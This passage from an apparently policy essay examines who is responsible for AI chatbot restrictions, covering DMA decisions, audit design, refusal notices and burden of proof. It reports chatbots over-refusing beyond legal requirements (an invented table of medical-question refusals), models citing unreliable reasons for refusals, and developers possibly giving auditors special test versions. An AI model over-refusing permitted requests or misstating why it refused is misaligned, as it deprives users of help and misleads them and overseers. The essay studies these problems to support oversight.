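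The template has gaps too. It covers only alternatives the company assessed, so a company that assessed none has none to report. It also covers measures the company has implemented, and a company could argue that this excludes a product it decided not to launch. The public sees only a non-confidential summary. The only consequence the template states for an incomplete report is that it may affect the Commission's priorities when it decides whether to open proceedings.

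### Why might regulators prefer to stay vague?

When a regulator states exactly what a rule requires, companies can challenge that specific reading. Apple (2026) accused the Commission of several legal errors in its draft measures for Google, even though the measures didn't bind Apple. One alleged error was extending the duty beyond the uses that a gatekeeper makes of its own features. Alphabet took the Commission to court on 28 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the Android decision. Litigation is slow and the Commission could lose, but a judge can settle a written disagreement about what the law requires. That is better for everyone else than two companies and a regulator contradicting each other in press statements.

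Precise rules also encourage creative compliance, as the British definition of a subsidiary did. The Commission tried to prevent this in the Android decision. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals access to it at the same time as its own services. The general duty in Article 6(7) still applies to features that the decision doesn't cover.

Staff time limits how many specification decisions the Commission can make. It needed almost six months, many technical meetings and a public consultation to specify 11 features for one company. It couldn't do this for every restriction in every chatbot, so these decisions make most sense for a few disputes that affect many people. A published list of things the law doesn't require could address many of the other disputes.

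Regulators also shape products in conversations that never lead to a formal decision. *The Anatomy of the DMA Process* (Feasey, Monti and De Streel, 2026) cites a case about Apple's iOS in which the Commission said that "intense regulatory dialogue" had led to new compliance measures. A design that comes out of such talks may be partly the regulator's idea even if no rule required it. An attribution record should therefore include who proposed the design. The regulator could keep a matching log of the changes it asked for and publish it after a delay. Banking supervisors, who keep such exchanges secret, would probably resist, but they could let a court or an independent inspector see the log in private.

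### What should auditors examine?

To find out who made a choice, an auditor has to ask whether the product could lawfully have behaved differently. New York City's hiring audits don't include this question, and a developer that sets the scope of its own audit has little reason to add it. A regulator or legislature should therefore set the scope.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes an audit model based on financial auditing. The auditor works from public criteria clear enough to give an unambiguous answer, has safeguards against conflicts of interest, and publishes at least part of the results. To show who made each choice, the criteria could include whether the developer names a legal provision for every restriction it blames on the law, and whether it recorded that provision before introducing the restriction.

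Lam and colleagues, who work with the auditing company BABL AI, mostly have the auditor check evidence that the developer has prepared. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lose the independence they need to judge them, but they accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. An attribution audit needs at least some direct testing, because a developer is unlikely to volunteer questions that make its explanation look false.

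An auditor needs at least black-box access, which is the ability to question the system and read its answers. Cen and Alur recommend this as a minimum because it doesn't expose the developer's code and the auditor can definitely attribute the results to the system. But they point out that it can't reveal what the developers intended. The auditor needs the developer's decision records to learn that, and earlier versions of the model and its filters to see what changed when the law took effect.

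The following invented figures show how an auditor could combine these comparisons. For two developers, they give the share of 1,000 medical questions that each developer's chatbot refuses.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, country with the law | 2% | 20% |
| Developer A, country without the law | 2% | 2% |
| Developer B, country with the law | 2% | 8% |

A's refusals rose by 18 percentage points only where the law applied, so the law probably prompted the increase. But A refuses 20% there and B refuses only 8%, so if B is complying, at least 12 of A's 20 percentage points are over-compliance or have some other cause. A could truthfully say that it changed its chatbot because of the law, but not that the law required all the refusals.

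Each comparison can mislead. If A sold a single version worldwide, its refusals would rise equally in both countries even though one country's law had prompted the change. B may be breaking the law or giving evasive answers instead of refusing, as with the Chinese chatbots. The auditor would therefore need to read the answers and ask the regulator whether it considers B's product lawful.

A developer could also prepare a special version for the auditor, much as some carmakers wrote software that recognised an emissions test. Auditors can guard against this by opening ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those from the version they were given. Access to old versions is harder to arrange, because developers would have to keep retired models and their filter settings for several years and protect them from theft. Auditors could run their tests on the developer's own computers,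 so that no copy of the model had to leave the company.

### What can a refusal message tell the user?

Few users will read an audit or an attribution record, but they do see when a chatbot refuses to answer. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, such as social media platforms, to explain why they restrict something a user has posted. If the platform considers the post illegal, it must cite the legal ground and explain why it applies. If the post breaks the platform's own terms, it must cite the contractual ground. The article doesn't cover a chatbot's refusal to answer a question, but lawmakers could similarly require developers to tell users whether a refusal is based on the law or on the developer's own rules.

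Evidence from the Digital Services Act suggests that companies may comply with such a duty only minimally. Platforms send their statements of reasons to a public database, and Brandes examined 25, each from a different platform. Eighteen, or 24 on a stricter reading, had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model did the first assessment and Brandes checked it, so another reader might reach somewhat different figures. The notices users received may also have contained more than the database entries.

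Developers' published descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, could help users work out where a refusal came from. If a refusal follows a rule in such a document, the company chose to adopt that rule, whatever its reason. If a refusal contradicts the document, it may be unintended or the result of an unpublished rule. The document would show much more clearly who made each choice if the developer marked each restriction as a legal requirement or company policy, cited the legal provision where there was one, and kept every old version online. Readers could then check whether a restriction was older than the law the company blamed for it.

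A model's own explanation is much weaker evidence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined the reasons models gave for refusing requests. Most models relied mainly on ethics, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time. They typically criticised the request or steered the user towards something else, and blamed the request rather than guidelines. Three older models mostly gave no reason, and GPT-4o gave none in 92% of cases. Users can't tell from any of these refusals whether a law was responsible.

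*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also gives reason to doubt models' explanations for their refusals. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text about social issues. When the models refused and gave a reason, they usually cited the text's length, content policy, misinformation or legal risk. The researchers don't assume that any of these was the real cause, since models learn in training what to write when they refuse. Although the researchers sent a shorter passage after a model's first complaint about length, such complaints made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. GPT-4.1 may have had difficulty with long texts, but a user couldn't tell that from the complaint alone. Likewise, a model's mention of "legal risk" is poor evidence that any law required the refusal.

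The company's software should therefore supply the reason wherever it can. When a filter blocks a question, the software can log which rule caused the block. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, includes such a log, called a Decision Trace. It records each safety decision with the responsibility involved, the policy behind it, the evidence consulted and the outcome. The age-check developer could use such a log to generate an accurate message: "Our keyword filter blocked this question. No law required us to block it."

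If the model itself refuses, there may be no rule to log. An accurate message would then be "The model declined to answer, and we know of no law that required this." *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns that a company can keep extensive logs and still be unable to say which step determined a particular decision. The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires doesn't solve this, because it describes the system in general rather than individual decisions.

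Companies might prefer to explain every refusal with "due to our policies and applicable law." A rule modelled on Article 17 could prevent this by requiring them to name a specific provision or call the refusal their own decision. Companies may also worry that detailed messages would help people evade their filters. That is a good reason not to reveal the blocked keyword, but a message can name the source of a rule without revealing what triggered the refusal.

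### Who should have to prove it?

The Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to demonstrate that it complies, but not to demonstrate that the Act required a design the gatekeeper blames on the Act. Courts did demand that kind of proof from brand drug manufacturers and carmakers that wanted to escape liability. Lawmakers could extend the principle to public statements by requiring a company that tells users "the law requires this" to support the claim if a regulator asks.

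Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, which starts with an assumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. They liken that assumption to a legal presumption, which the other side must overturn. If an auditor presumes that the law required a restriction, a developer benefits from keeping poor records, because thin evidence leaves the presumption in place. The developer has a reason to keep good records if the auditor instead presumes that the law did not require the restriction.

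The opposite presumption would also penalize some honest companies. Suppose companies make 100 claims that a law required a restriction, and 70 are true. If they can document 60 of the true claims and none of the false ones, the rule rejects all 30 false claims but also 10 true ones. The penalty for an undocumented claim should therefore be mild, such as having to correct the notice, with fines only for claims the company knew were false. A company that was unsure about the law could avoid the problem by saying it blocked something because it wasn't certain it was legal, which is easier to prove than a claim that the law required the block.

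Some companies can't prove a true claim because the law forbids them to disclose the evidence. A bank may hold a confidential letter from its supervisor, and a developer may have received a secret government order. The regulator would have to confirm or deny such claims privately to a court. If the government refuses, the company's silence isn't proof that the company made the choice.

A company can keep security details private and still show who made each decision. It could give the regulator the full record and publish a summary, as gatekeepers do with their compliance reports under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The summary could omit how a filter works but should still include the legal provision, the option chosen and whether the company had lawful alternatives. The regulator would need to check what the company left out, because it could label an embarrassing reason as a security detail.

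These measures don't work well against a company that writes false records from the start. An employee who was present when the choice was made may be the only person who can contradict the records, and is unlikely to speak up without protection from dismissal. The Digital Markets Act amended the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers to protect people who report breaches of the Act. But falsely blaming the Act for a product decision may not breach it, so an employee who exposed this might not be covered. Lawmakers could close this gap by making it an offence to file a false attribution record and protecting anyone who reports one. Investigators would still have to check the employee's account, since an engineer who heard a manager call the law an excuse may never have seen the regulator's letter.
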